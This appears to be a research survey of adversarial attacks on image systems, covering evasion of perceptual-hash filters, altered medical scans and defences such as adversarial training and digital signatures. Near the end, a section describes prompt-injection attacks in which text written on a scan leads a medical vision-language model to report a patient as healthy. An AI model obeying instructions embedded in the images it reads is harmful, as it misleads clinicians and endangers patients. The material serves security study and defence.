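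Platforms use classifiers to judge new images and perceptual hashes to recognise known ones. Classifiers do badly on material unlike their training examples. Facebook's classifiers missed the live broadcast of the attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019. Rosen (2019) explained on the company's behalf, in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, that such footage was too rare to train on. A filter that flagged everything similar might also have overwhelmed reviewers with harmless video-game streams.

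Hash matching needs only one example of a banned file, whose fingerprint the platform adds to its list. Platforms use this method to find pirated films, terrorist videos, intimate images shared without consent and child-abuse material.

### How a hash match works

A platform can look for near matches to an image with a perceptual hash, which changes only slightly when the image is slightly altered. A cryptographic hash finds only exact copies, because changing a single pixel changes the hash completely.

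Farid (2021), in *An Overview of Perceptual Hashing*, explains the principle with a deliberately crude hash, which consists of a picture's average red, green and blue values on a scale from 0 to 255. A photograph of a welder has the hash (92, 88, 73) and one of a sunflower has (155, 153, 17). The distance between two such hashes is

d = √[(r₁ − r₂)² + (g₁ − g₂)² + (b₁ − b₂)²].

Resizing the welder photograph might change its hash to (91, 88, 73), a distance of 1 from the original hash. The sunflower's hash is √(63² + 65² + 56²), or about 106, from the original. The platform chooses a threshold T and treats two images as a match if the distance d between their hashes is at most T. With T = 10, the resized copy would match and the sunflower would not.

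This hash is too crude for real use because many unrelated pictures have the same average colour, and adding a red border changes a picture's average. A better version divides the picture into 36 blocks and records how sharply neighbouring pixels differ in each. With this version, Farid found that distorted copies of the welder photograph were up to 0.52 away from the original, while two unrelated pictures were 0.60 and 0.63 away. A threshold of 0.55 would separate them, but the gap is narrow, and among billions of uploads some unrelated pictures would probably fall below the threshold.

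Many hashes in use are strings of ones and zeros, and the distance between two hashes is the number of positions where they differ. PDQ, an open-source hash from Facebook, has 256 positions.

The same method works for video if the platform hashes individual frames. A three-minute video at 30 frames per second has 5,400 frames, but sampling one per second leaves 180. The platform then needs a second threshold for the number of frames that must match. It can find a banned clip inside a longer video by looking for the longest run of matching frames. It can also match the soundtrack separately.

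### The cost of a looser threshold

Editing a banned picture moves its fingerprint away from the one on the list. Raising the threshold T catches more of these edited copies but also matches more harmless files.

Suppose that a platform receives a billion uploads a day and that one innocent file in 10 million wrongly matches the list. The number of wrong flags is then

1,000,000,000 / 10,000,000 = 100 a day.

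A few reviewers could check these. A looser threshold that raised the rate to one in a million would produce 1,000 wrong flags a day. A rate of one in 10,000, which Farid calls untenable for a major platform, would produce 100,000.

The share of flags that are correct also depends on how many banned copies people upload. Suppose people upload 1,000 a day. If the tighter threshold catches 80% of them, the platform gets 800 correct flags and 100 wrong ones, so 11% of its flags are wrong. If the looser threshold catches 90%, it gets 900 correct flags and 1,000 wrong ones. The platform catches 100 more banned copies, but more than half of its flags are now wrong, so it can no longer safely delete flagged files without checking them.

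A longer list has a similar effect. If a single comparison produces a false match with probability p, and the list contains N fingerprints, the chance that an innocent file matches at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ,

which is about N·p when this product is small. A list five times as long therefore produces about five times as many wrong flags, even if the threshold stays the same.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026), in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, measured the trade-off for PhotoDNA, a Microsoft hash that many large platforms use. They compared 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, including several thousand duplicates, with one another and counted how many duplicates the hash missed and how many different pictures it wrongly matched.

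| Threshold | Pairs of different pictures wrongly matched | Duplicates missed |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter | 1 | 24.1% |
| Looser | 32 | 17.8% |

The hash missed about a fifth of the duplicates, even though nobody had altered these pictures to escape detection. The researchers confirmed in discussions with Microsoft that the results apply to the version in use.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel contrast their result with an often-repeated estimate of at most one false match in 50 billion. They say the source of that estimate does not explain how it was reached. The two results are closer if the estimate refers to individual comparisons between two photographs. About 198,000 distinct photographs form 19.6 billion pairs, and one of those pairs falsely matched at the tighter threshold.

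Even at such a low rate, by the formula above, a list of 100,000 fingerprints would produce about 5,100 wrong flags per billion uploads at the tighter threshold and about 163,000 at the looser one. These figures are rough. The first depends on a single false match, and most of the photographs showed white celebrities facing the camera, pictures that resemble one another more than ordinary uploads do.

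### Calculated changes in the laboratory

*Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye, 2021) tested whether calculated perturbations could defeat perceptual hashing. The paper responded to proposals for *client-side scanning*, in which software on a user's phone checks images before an encrypted messaging service sends them.

The researchers tested five hashing algorithms on ImageNet photographs without faces. In each of ten runs, they put 100,000 photographs on the list of banned images and tried to alter 1,000 of them so they no longer matched. In this black-box attack, the simulated attacker could obtain the fingerprint of any image as often as necessary, and knew the system's threshold and distance measure.

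The attack succeeded on more than 99.9% of the images. Across five algorithms, each tested at three thresholds, it failed on only one image, in one run against one algorithm. Looser thresholds required larger changes, but even at the loosest, changes that the researchers considered imperceptible were enough for 73.4% to 100% of the images, depending on the algorithm. The researchers judged imperceptibility using calculated measures of similarity, not viewers' judgements.

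They also estimated how many innocent images each threshold would flag on WhatsApp, whose users shared about 4.5 billion images a day in 2017.

| Algorithm | Wrong flags per day, tightest threshold | Middle threshold | Loosest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDQ | 1 million | 130 million | 1.6 billion |
| pHash | 2 million | 104 million | 3.3 billion |
| dHash | 3 million | 106 million | 796 million |
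| pHash, continuous version | 18 million | 179 million | 660 million |
| aHash | 175 million | 496 million | 1.1 billion |

A platform therefore could not stop this attack by loosening the threshold. Even at the lowest estimate, for PDQ, about one innocent image in 4,500 would match, compared with one in 10 million in the earlier example. When the list grew from 100,000 to 500,000 banned images, PDQ's rate rose from about 0.02% to 0.11%, consistent with the formula for longer lists.

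Jain and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the altered image no longer matched its own original, even if it matched another image on the list by accident. With 500,000 images on the list and the loosest threshold, only 3.4% of the altered images matched nothing on the list under pHash, and 23.4% under PDQ. However, a system with these settings would also flag a large share of innocent images. The researchers also say that longer fingerprints might make the attack harder, although they would reveal more about the user's pictures.

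The most important assumption is that the attacker has access to fingerprints. This is realistic for client-side scanning, because the hashing software is on the attacker's own phone. Apple proposed such a system in 2021 and withdrew it after criticism, but Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel extracted its hash, NeuralHash, from an iPhone. A platform that computes fingerprints on its own servers reveals much less, unless it uses an open-source hash that anyone can run.

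Uploaders may be able to evade a filter even when its workings are secret. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a review of client-side scanning, reports that Hao and colleagues showed server-side matching could be evaded with only limited queries. It adds that a change that confuses one hashing algorithm is likely to confuse many others. In *Adversarial attacks that matter*, Carlini names content filtering as a real target for research, but notes that the attacker may not know the model or how the platform preprocesses images.

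### Altered pictures in illicit advertising

In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) looked for altered images on real platforms. They studied sexually explicit pictures that advertisers used to promote pornographic apps, gambling sites and other illicit products. Between March and August 2018, they downloaded 4,042,698 images from the Chinese forum site Baidu Tieba and the Chinese microblogging service Sina Weibo.

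Advertisers have to tell viewers where to go, so the researchers' software first selected images that contained text or a QR code. It then located the people in each image and checked those areas separately for explicit content. Finally, the researchers ran the explicit images through four detectors, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, and kept those that at least one detector had missed. This left 4,353 altered images, or about one in every 930 they had downloaded.

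In a test on 500 hand-labelled images, half of them altered advertisements, the software found 85% of the altered ones, and 91% of its flags were correct. The share of correct flags could be much lower among millions of mostly harmless pictures, but Yuan and colleagues describe more than 4,000 of their finds as confirmed.

They sorted the changes into seven kinds:

| Kind of change | Share of the altered images |
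|---|---|
| Added noise | 48.9% |
| Covering part of the picture | 34.8% |
| Rotation | 24.9% |
| Blurring | 19.0% |
| Changed colours | 3.7% |
| Added texture | 3.0% |
| Transparency or overlaid pictures | 1.0% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many images combined several changes. People could easily see the alterations, but the pictures kept enough of their content to attract customers. Gilmer and colleagues call changes of this kind content-preserving perturbations.

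Each detector caught between 28.5% and 39.7% of the images, and 35.6% got past all four. These rates understate how well the detectors catch altered pictures in general, because the researchers had excluded every picture that all four caught. The detectors also missed different images, so together they caught 64.4%, far more than the best one did alone.

Yuan and colleagues then searched their collection for calculated perturbations by looking for clear pictures with almost invisible changes that had got past all four detectors. They found none. To check that their software had not overlooked such pictures, they made 200 adversarial examples that all fooled Yahoo's detector, and the software found 196 of them. They concluded that the advertisers probably relied on a fixed set of editing tricks.

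The check makes the negative result more convincing, but the search could have missed some attacks because the researchers looked for images that had fooled all four detectors. A perturbation calculated for one detector might have fooled only that one. The 200 test images were also not designed to fool the researchers' own software.

An account could still be banned after its picture got past a filter. By the end of August 2018, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts that had posted altered pictures, while 399 of the 472 Weibo accounts were still active. The advertisers used enough accounts to continue despite such losses. One campaign on Tieba used 1,314 accounts and 1,325 altered images, of which 1,238 were versions of the same picture.

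The problem may be smaller outside Chinese platforms. In a brief search of 80,000 Twitter images, the researchers found only six altered advertisements. They suggest that strict censorship gives advertisers on Chinese platforms more reason to disguise their pictures.

### The Christchurch video

The Christchurch attacker streamed the killings live on Facebook. Fewer than 200 people watched the broadcast, and the original video had about 4,000 views before Facebook removed it. By then, someone had posted a link to a copy on another site. Facebook hashed the original so its software could find and remove visually similar copies. In the first 24 hours, the company removed about 1.5 million copies, more than 1.2 million of them at upload (Sonderby, 2019, *Update on New Zealand*).

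The remaining 300,000 or so had already appeared on the site. Rosen attributed the failures to the number of different versions. Facebook found more than 800 that were visually distinct. A core group of users worked together to upload versions edited to defeat detection. Many other people accidentally made the video harder to match, for example by filming a television with a phone or recording a computer screen. Websites also re-cut the video into new formats.

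Of the copies it found, Facebook therefore blocked about 80% before anyone could see them. The other 20% includes copies changed by accident, and Facebook did not say how many were changed deliberately, so the figure does not measure how often deliberate evasion succeeded. The total also leaves out copies that Facebook never found. Farid notes that nobody outside the company knows how long the 300,000 stayed online or how many people watched them, and that copies were still available on Facebook and other sites more than two years later. Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* reports that Facebook later raised its count to 4.5 million removed pieces of content related to the attack, but that figure covers more than first-day copies of the video.

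Facebook responded by matching the soundtrack, which could identify copies that looked too different for its video matching to catch. It also shared more than 800 versions of the video with other companies through the database of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry group.

Adding the fingerprints of new versions to the list works well when many people share the same version. If the 1.5 million copies fell into about 800 versions, each version had nearly 1,900 copies on average, and listing its fingerprint could have blocked many later uploads. This would work less well against changes calculated to evade the filter. When Jain and colleagues altered the same picture 50 times, the fingerprints of the results typically differed from each other by about the matching threshold, so listing one altered copy would often not have caught the next.

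### Reports from 2025 and 2026

Platforms still face sudden waves of uploads after attacks. GIFCT activated its incident response 14 times in 2025 (*Our Impact in 2025*, 2026), up from seven in 2024 (*Our Impact in 2024*). These figures count violent events with an online element, so they do not show how often people altered the footage or whether the alterations got past filters.

More platforms are adopting hash matching. In *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026), the British communications regulator Ofcom recommended it for finding intimate images shared without consent. SWGfL's *Preventing and Responding to Intimate Image Abuse* says platforms should have hash matching or another effective measure in place by 30 September 2026.

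Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) leaves the threshold to each platform, which should balance *precision*, the share of its matches that are correct, against *recall*, the share of banned copies that it catches. The platform should consider how common the banned images are on its service and how well it can identify false matches. It should record its reasons in writing and review the balance at least every six months.

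In the earlier example, loosening the threshold raised recall from 80% to 90% but lowered precision from 89% to 47%. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026) advises platforms that favour recall to have people check a larger share of matches. It also says quality checks will probably need to cover illegal images that the matching missed but users reported or the platform found by sampling. Such checks could reveal altered copies that never appear in a count of matches.

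An earlier technical report from the regulator Ofcom, *Perceptual hashing technology*, warns that precisely calculated changes to a file can hide harmful content or cause false matches with harmless files. The report draws on research to describe a possible weakness, so it is not evidence that uploaders have used the method.

### Ordinary editing or calculated changes?

The evidence for ordinary editing is strongest in the study of illicit advertising, because the researchers examined the pictures and searched specifically for calculated perturbations. The Christchurch reports describe deliberate edits but not how people made them. Facebook counted versions that looked different from one another, which a nearly invisible perturbation would not have produced. Its figures therefore can't rule out that a few uploaders calculated their changes, although nothing in its account suggests that any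 did.

Uploaders have good reason to prefer editing. Their viewers, like those of pirated boxing matches, will tolerate a poor picture, so the edits can be visible. Someone who only wants a post to stay up for a few hours can also try several edits and see which get past the filter. A calculated change would be more useful to someone who needed a clean copy or expected the platform to blocklist each altered version as it appeared.

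The Christchurch case also gives some support to the view that attacks expose general faults. People who filmed a television caused the same kind of matching failure as people who deliberately tried to defeat the filter, so a hash that better withstands ordinary changes would help against both. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) compared several methods on a million AI-generated pictures and found that DinoHash, a newer hash, withstood ordinary changes significantly better than NeuralHash.

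## Medical images: who would attack them, and would it work?

Small changes to a medical image can reverse a research classifier's diagnosis, especially if the attacker has a copy of the model or one built in the same way. It is less clear who would make them. An intruder in a hospital's network could usually do the same harm more easily by editing the patient's record. A more plausible attacker is a clinic or company that already holds the images and sends them to an insurer or regulator. This attack would work only if the insurer or regulator used software to assess the images, and in 2019 the main proponent of the argument could find none that did. The laboratory results therefore support the view that the weakness is serious, but the evidence about motive and opportunity supports those who doubt that anyone would exploit it.

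### Money, disputed diagnoses and old software

The case for concern comes mainly from two papers led by Samuel Finlayson of Harvard Medical School. Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018) wrote *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* for computer scientists, and Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) wrote *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* for doctors and policymakers.

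Both papers start with the money at stake in health care. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on health care in 2016, and one study estimated that medical fraud cost up to $272 billion in 2011. American doctors and hospitals send insurers codes for each patient's diagnoses and treatments, and the codes determine the payment. Some providers *upcode*, or bill for a more expensive service than the one they performed. Insurers look for upcoding with software that increasingly relies on machine learning.

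Some of the manipulation is not clearly fraud. The Endocrine Society's website advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to reject that combination. It recommended billing instead for the separate conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. Each code is accurate, but the doctor has chosen the set that will get the claim approved. Finlayson and colleagues expect people who do this with codes to do it with images too, once insurers ask for images as proof.

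A dermatologist might attack an image classifier to get paid for unnecessary surgery. One in Florida was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. To prevent such fraud, an insurer could require a classifier to confirm from a photograph that a mole needs to be removed. A dishonest dermatologist might then send photographs of other patients' moles. But skin photographs, retinal images and X-rays are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so the insurer could compare each new image with the patient's earlier ones. If the dermatologist instead made small changes to the patient's own photograph to fool the classifier, the image would pass that check because its distinctive features would still be there.

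Companies, as well as doctors, could alter medical images. If a regulator let software measure tumours in a drug trial, the company running the trial could alter the scans taken after treatment. An insurer that had to pay for eye surgery whenever a classifier found disease could alter images of mild cases.

Finlayson and colleagues also argue that medicine gives attackers unusual opportunities. Specialists often disagree about borderline images, so a reviewer may be unable to prove that the classifier's answer is wrong. Clinics take images with standard positioning and exposure, so a perturbation does not have to work from different viewpoints, as it does on a road sign. Hospitals are also slow to replace software, so a weakness in a diagnostic tool could last for years. In 2013, most hospitals still used a system of disease codes published in 1978, although a revised version had come out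 in 1990.

### Tests on three clinical tasks

To test whether such attacks would work, Finlayson and colleagues built three classifiers modelled on leading medical systems. The first detected diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage, in photographs of the retina. The second detected a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and the third detected melanoma, a skin cancer, in close-up photographs of moles.

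The researchers tried an invisible perturbation spread over the whole image and a visible patch that worked on any image. They prepared each attack first on the target model and then on a separately trained surrogate. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy.

| Images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Invisible change, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
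| Invisible change, transfer | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Calculated patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Calculated patch, transfer | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch made from an ordinary image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

Each classifier had only two possible answers, so an accuracy of zero means the attack produced the wrong diagnosis every time. The last row is a control, for which the researchers took patches from images that the classifier had labelled most confidently with the wrong diagnosis. These patches did much less damage than the calculated ones, so covering part of the picture explains only a small part of the effect.

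In the transfer attacks with invisible changes, the classifiers' average confidence was still between 90.9% and 92.6%, so a clinic that sent only uncertain cases to a doctor would miss most of these errors.

These transfer tests were easy for the attacker because the surrogate had the same network design as the target. It was also trained on the same images, as Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*. An outside attacker may have neither the design nor the training images.

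### What an attacker has to know

Bortsova and colleagues measured how much each advantage matters, using retinal photographs, chest X-rays, and microscope images of lymph nodes to which breast cancer may have spread. They limited each change to about 1% of the brightness range, the largest size that still looked subtle to them in all three kinds of image.

They also studied *pre-training*. Developers of medical classifiers often start with a network already trained to recognise everyday objects in ImageNet photographs, then train it further on medical images. Two networks that start this way may keep some of the same weaknesses.

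The researchers scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher disease score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A score near 0 means the attack has made the model give the healthy image the higher disease score in almost every such pair.

| Target and surrogate | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
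|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, pre-trained target | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| No attack, target trained from scratch | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Both pre-trained, same design | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Both trained from scratch, same design | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Both pre-trained, different designs | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Both trained from scratch, different designs | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

Pre-training improved the retina model most, but also made it much easier to attack. It didn't improve the lymph node model, and for that task the attack worked better between models trained from scratch. Developers may therefore face a trade-off, because pre-training can both make a model more accurate and help an attacker build a good surrogate.

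In all the tests in the table, the surrogate and the target were trained on the same images. Bortsova and colleagues then trained surrogates on images of different patients. This made the attacks much weaker for all three kinds of image when the two models had the same design, but when the designs already differed, it weakened them substantially further only for retinal images. Attacks on models trained from scratch on a small separate set of images had hardly any effect.

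An outsider might do even worse against a real hospital, because the two groups of patients came from the same public collection and a hospital's own images would probably differ more. On the other hand, the simulated attacker could not query the target, whereas a clinic that regularly submits claims would at least learn which ones the insurer approved and could use that to improve its next attempt.

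Bortsova and colleagues advise developers to keep their designs secret and not to rely only on standard networks and public images. This advice conflicts with medicine's need for openness, and Finlayson and colleagues expect developers to publish their designs so that other experts can check them. In *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*, Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022) raise the possibility that an attacker could buy the product and extract the model from it. Secrecy would then offer little protection.

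### Why chest X-ray results differ

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 16 earlier papers on attacks against chest X-ray classifiers. Each paper used a single collection of X-rays, and nine tested only one network design. Nine reduced the task to a choice between two answers, although one X-ray can show several diseases.

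Their own models gave a score to each of 18 possible findings. To judge the answers, they compared the k highest-scoring findings with the top k in the correct labels:

accuracy = (number of findings in both lists) / k.

A model scores 67% for k = 3 if two of its top three findings are correct. The researchers then used full knowledge of the model to change each pixel's brightness by at most one level out of 255. The table shows four of their six models, all tested on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

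| Source of the training images | Accuracy under attack, top finding | Top three findings |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 13.8% | 21.4% |
| CheXpert | 1.6% | 6.3% |
| PadChest | 8.3% | 34.9% |
| All three collections | 4.8% | 32.1% |

The NIH model did best on the top finding, and the PadChest model on the top three. Accuracy also depended on where the test images came from. The PadChest model's top-three accuracy was 53.6% on X-rays from its own collection and 22.7% on those from CheXpert.

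Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that earlier reports of 100% success are far from true in general. But their comparison gives no scores on the same measure for unaltered images, so the attack may not have caused some of the errors. The same doubt applies to their results for the NIH model, which named the top finding correctly 13.8% of the time when the attacker knew its internals and 15.7% to 15.8% of the time when the attack came from any of the other models. These scores could be so close because the attack transferred almost perfectly, or because the model would have got many of the images wrong anyway.

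Confusing two diseases that need different treatments also does more harm than confusing two that need the same one. The researchers therefore designed an attack that pushed each model towards diseases that rarely occur with its original top finding. This reduced the top-three accuracy of the model trained on all three collections from 32.1% to 11.1%. An attack success rate that counts every wrong label equally would not reflect how harmful the errors are.

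### Tampering that also deceives doctors

Some attacks change what the image shows. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) used an image generator to add lung tumours to CT scans (three-dimensional X-ray images) and to erase real ones. Three radiologists examined 70 altered scans and 30 genuine ones. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of the cases with an added tumour and judged the patient healthy in 94% of the cases with an erased tumour.

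The radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the cases with tumours added and 87% of those with tumours removed after the researchers told them about the tampering. A lung cancer screening model got every altered scan wrong.

People misread these scans too, so they are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. The screening model may even have described the altered scan correctly, since the image did show a tumour, or no longer showed one. These scans are also more dangerous in one respect, because a second reading by a doctor provides much less protection.

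Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) tested the same kind of tampering on mammograms in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*. They trained a classifier to detect breast cancer, then used generators to remove cancerous tissue from images or add it. The classifier had labelled 363 of the test images correctly, and its answer changed on 251 of them (69.1%) after they were altered. Removing cancer worked in 42 of 44 cases, and adding it worked in 209 of 319.

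Five breast-imaging specialists then looked at a mix of real and altered mammograms and judged whether each image was real, not whether it showed cancer. They each spotted between 29% and 71% of the altered images. The least experienced reader correctly identified 44% of the altered images and 61% of the real ones, which is little better than guessing.

Even the best reader would raise too many false alarms in a busy clinic. She spotted 71% of the altered images and recognised 94% of the real ones. If one mammogram in 10,000 were altered, she would wrongly question about 600 real images and have a 71% chance of catching the altered one.

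The researchers also trained the readers by showing them 100 pairs of real and altered images. One reader then spotted 65% of the altered images, up from 51%, but her recognition of real ones fell from 65% to 49%. Another improved from 35% to 51% at spotting altered images and got only slightly worse at recognizing real ones. The least experienced reader got worse at spotting altered images.

Zhou and colleagues consider invisible noise easier for an expert to catch than a realistic change to the image, because the classifier's wrong answer doesn't match what the image shows. Bortsova and colleagues think attackers are more likely to use noise, because realistic tampering is difficult and needs a lot of training data. Noise is enough if only software reads the image, but an attacker who has to deceive a doctor must change the visible content.

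### Between the scanner and the report

An intruder could alter a scan on its way over the hospital network to the archive, in the archive itself, or on the computer where a radiologist opens it.

Mirsky and colleagues tested the first of these opportunities in a working hospital, with its permission. They connected a small device between a CT scanner and the network and intercepted a medical dummy's scan, which the network had sent in readable form. They learned that hospitals do not commonly encrypt this internal traffic, partly because older equipment can't handle encryption.

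This shows that an intruder could reach the images, but it does not address Raff and colleagues' objection that changing the patient's record is easier. The objection is even stronger for an invisible perturbation, which would not deceive a doctor who read the image.

The objection is weaker when the attacker is someone who submits images for payment. A clinic that photographs a mole and sends the picture to an insurer already controls the file, so it does not have to break into anything. If the insurer wanted the image as independent proof, changing the record would not be enough. Raff and colleagues object to the assumption that attackers have full knowledge of the model, and they rate attacks with partial or no inside knowledge as "realistic" in general.

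However, a dishonest clinic probably would not have the insurer's model, so it would need a transfer attack. The results of Bortsova and colleagues are therefore a better guide to its chances of success than the white-box accuracy of zero.

An attacker would also have simpler options. In *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019), Finlayson suggests that many doctors who would hesitate to send a fake image might be willing to rotate a real one or choose the most favourable of several. This resembles the sceptics' test set attack, in which the attacker looks for an ordinary input that the model gets wrong.

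Rotation also somewhat supports the view that attacks expose a general fault, because a dermatologist can hold the camera at any angle and might accidentally take a picture that changes the diagnosis.

In the same FAQ, Finlayson said attacks on medical images were still hypothetical and not very realistic, because he could find no insurer or regulator that used image software for approvals. He expected this to change as more products reached the market. He thought people were unlikely to use such attacks to injure patients, noting that few had seemed motivated to hack pacemakers, although the methods had existed for more than a decade.

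### Five defences and a digital signature

Levy and colleagues rebuilt five published defences for medical classifiers and attacked each one with changes designed to get past it. The designers had assumed that the attacker would ignore the defence. The table shows accuracy on the classification tasks.

| Defence and images | Unaltered | Designers' own attack | Attack aimed at the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
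| Detector of unusual network activity, chest X-rays | 95.2% | 90.4% | 4% |
| Average of several models, CT images | 84.7% | 80.4% | 0% |
| Noise removal, chest X-rays | 85.5% | 43.2% | 3% |
| Extra network layers, chest X-rays | 84.6% | 50% | 22.9% |
| Adversarial training with a detector, chest X-rays | 79.5% | 45.4% | 19.4% |
| Adversarial training with a detector, retinal scans | 99% | 52.1% | 14.1% |

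The noise-removal defence failed even though the attackers prepared their changes on surrogate models. The extra layers seemed to make the designers' own attack more effective, since the undefended model kept 62.3% accuracy. Levy and colleagues used a different network from the original for two of the defences, so the designers' versions might have given somewhat different results.

Instead of relying on such defences, Levy and colleagues recommend keeping attackers away from the images. Hospitals can encrypt their internal traffic and update their systems, whereas a carmaker can't control who touches a road sign. They also recommend digital signatures, which reveal whether a file has changed:

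1. The scanner computes a cryptographic hash of the image.
2. It encrypts the hash with a private key that only the scanner holds. The result is the signature.
3. The diagnostic software decrypts the signature with a matching public key and computes the hash of the image it received.
4. If the two hashes differ, someone or something has changed the file.

Unlike a defence inside the classifier, checking an image's digital signature does not depend on recognising an attack. DICOM, the standard format for medical images, already has a field for signatures, and some scanners can create them.

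How much a signature helps depends on where the attacker makes the change.

| Place of the change | Possible attacker | Would the signature reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| In front of the camera | Clinic staff | No |
| Between scanner and archive | Intruder or staff | Yes |
| In the archive or on a workstation | Intruder or staff | Yes |
| Before submission to an insurer | The clinic itself | Yes, if the insurer checks the scanner's signature |

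The last row matters most for fraud. An insurer would have to require the original signed file, and the clinic must not be able to sign a new version with the scanner's key. Finlayson and colleagues propose a similar check. The clinic would store a hash of the image when it is captured, and investigators would compare it with the file that reached the algorithm. They suggest extending the rules that already govern American clinical laboratories to cover such measures.

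Neither check would stop a clinic from rotating the camera or choosing a favourable picture. Finlayson and colleagues also point out that someone could attach a patch to the camera's lens so that it appeared in the original image, though anyone who looked at the picture could see it. Hospitals are also slow to replace old equipment, a problem that Finlayson and colleagues raised about defences in general and that applies to signatures too.

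### Models that read instructions

Researchers have also begun to study attacks on vision-language models used in medicine. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) examined models for cancer medicine in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, and Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) examined models that advise surgeons in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*.

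An attacker could add a written instruction to a scan, such as a few words to make the model report that the patient is healthy, just as driving models obeyed instructions on roadside signs. A clinician might overlook the words if they are faint or very small.

An attacker doesn't need a surrogate that resembles the target to write such an instruction, so private training images and an unusual network design, which made pixel attacks less effective in tests by Bortsova and colleagues, would offer less protection. A signature would still reveal text added after the scan, but not words that were already in front of the camera. A doctor who read the image independently could also notice the model's mistake, because the added words would not hide the disease.

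### Research models and real cases

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration announced its first approval of image software that could make a diagnosis without a clinician's input. None of the classifier experiments described here attacked that system or any other authorised product. Finlayson and colleagues say that some of their models had designs already in clinical use, so similar weaknesses in products are plausible. The success rates of their attacks may not carry over to those products, because a company may train its product on private images.

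Evidence of malicious use is also thin. Finlayson and colleagues wrote in March 2019 that advanced adversarial attacks had "yet to be found" in health care, and Raff and colleagues' later review of cases included none on medical images. Attacks on borderline images would be especially hard to recognise. But the medical fraud that Finlayson and colleagues describe relied on misleading codes, exaggerated treatment times and unnecessary operations. While those methods make money, a dishonest clinic has little reason to learn how to make adversarial images.

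## Can the weakness be removed or contained?

Nobody has removed the weakness from image classifiers, even for tiny test pictures. The best model on the standard benchmark still gets about a quarter of attacked pictures wrong, and most other defences failed against attacks designed specifically for them. This supports the researchers who see a serious danger. As the sceptics argue, measures outside the model can make attacks slower, easier to notice or less harmful, but few researchers have tested these measures against an attacker who plans for them.

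### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is still the main way to make a model more robust. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write it as a problem with two nested parts:

minimise over θ: the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here θ stands for the model's weights, δ for the perturbation, and L for the loss, which grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label y. The inner part is a search for the perturbation within the limit ε that raises the loss most, and the outer part is a search for weights that keep the loss low despite that perturbation.

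One training step works like this:

1. The software takes a batch of pictures with their correct labels and adds a small random change to each.
2. It calculates how the loss depends on each pixel value, and moves every value slightly in the direction that raises the loss.
3. It trims any change larger than ε, then repeats the calculation from the new picture, often ten times in all.
4. It adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures, using the original labels.

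An ordinary training step only adjusts the model's weights, using unaltered pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a step with ten rounds of attack takes nine times as much computation.

A linear classifier shows the effect of adversarial training. The worst change an attacker can make lowers the score of a correctly labelled picture by ε · Σ|w_i|, so adversarial training keeps a weight only if it adds more to the score than an attacker can subtract through it. Suppose a faint texture raises one pixel value by 0.01 in pictures of cats, and ε is 8/255, or about 0.031. In ordinary training, a positive weight w on that value is useful because it adds 0.01·w to the "cat" score. But an attacker can lower the value by 0.031, which changes the contribution to 0.01·w − 0.031·w, or −0.021·w, so adversarial training pushes the weight towards zero. The model becomes harder to fool but loses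 a useful non-robust feature.

Versions of adversarial training that use less computation attack each picture only once per training step, but they can fail when the model learns to resist that single attack and nothing stronger. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), one such method failed in half of its runs. With a safeguard added, it succeeded in all four runs and classified 50.5% of attacked pictures correctly.

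### The best results so far

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, most of them white-box. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures a model still gets right under attack. CIFAR-100, which appears in the table, is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Test pictures and limit ε | Model | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
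| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best model | 93.68% | 73.71% |
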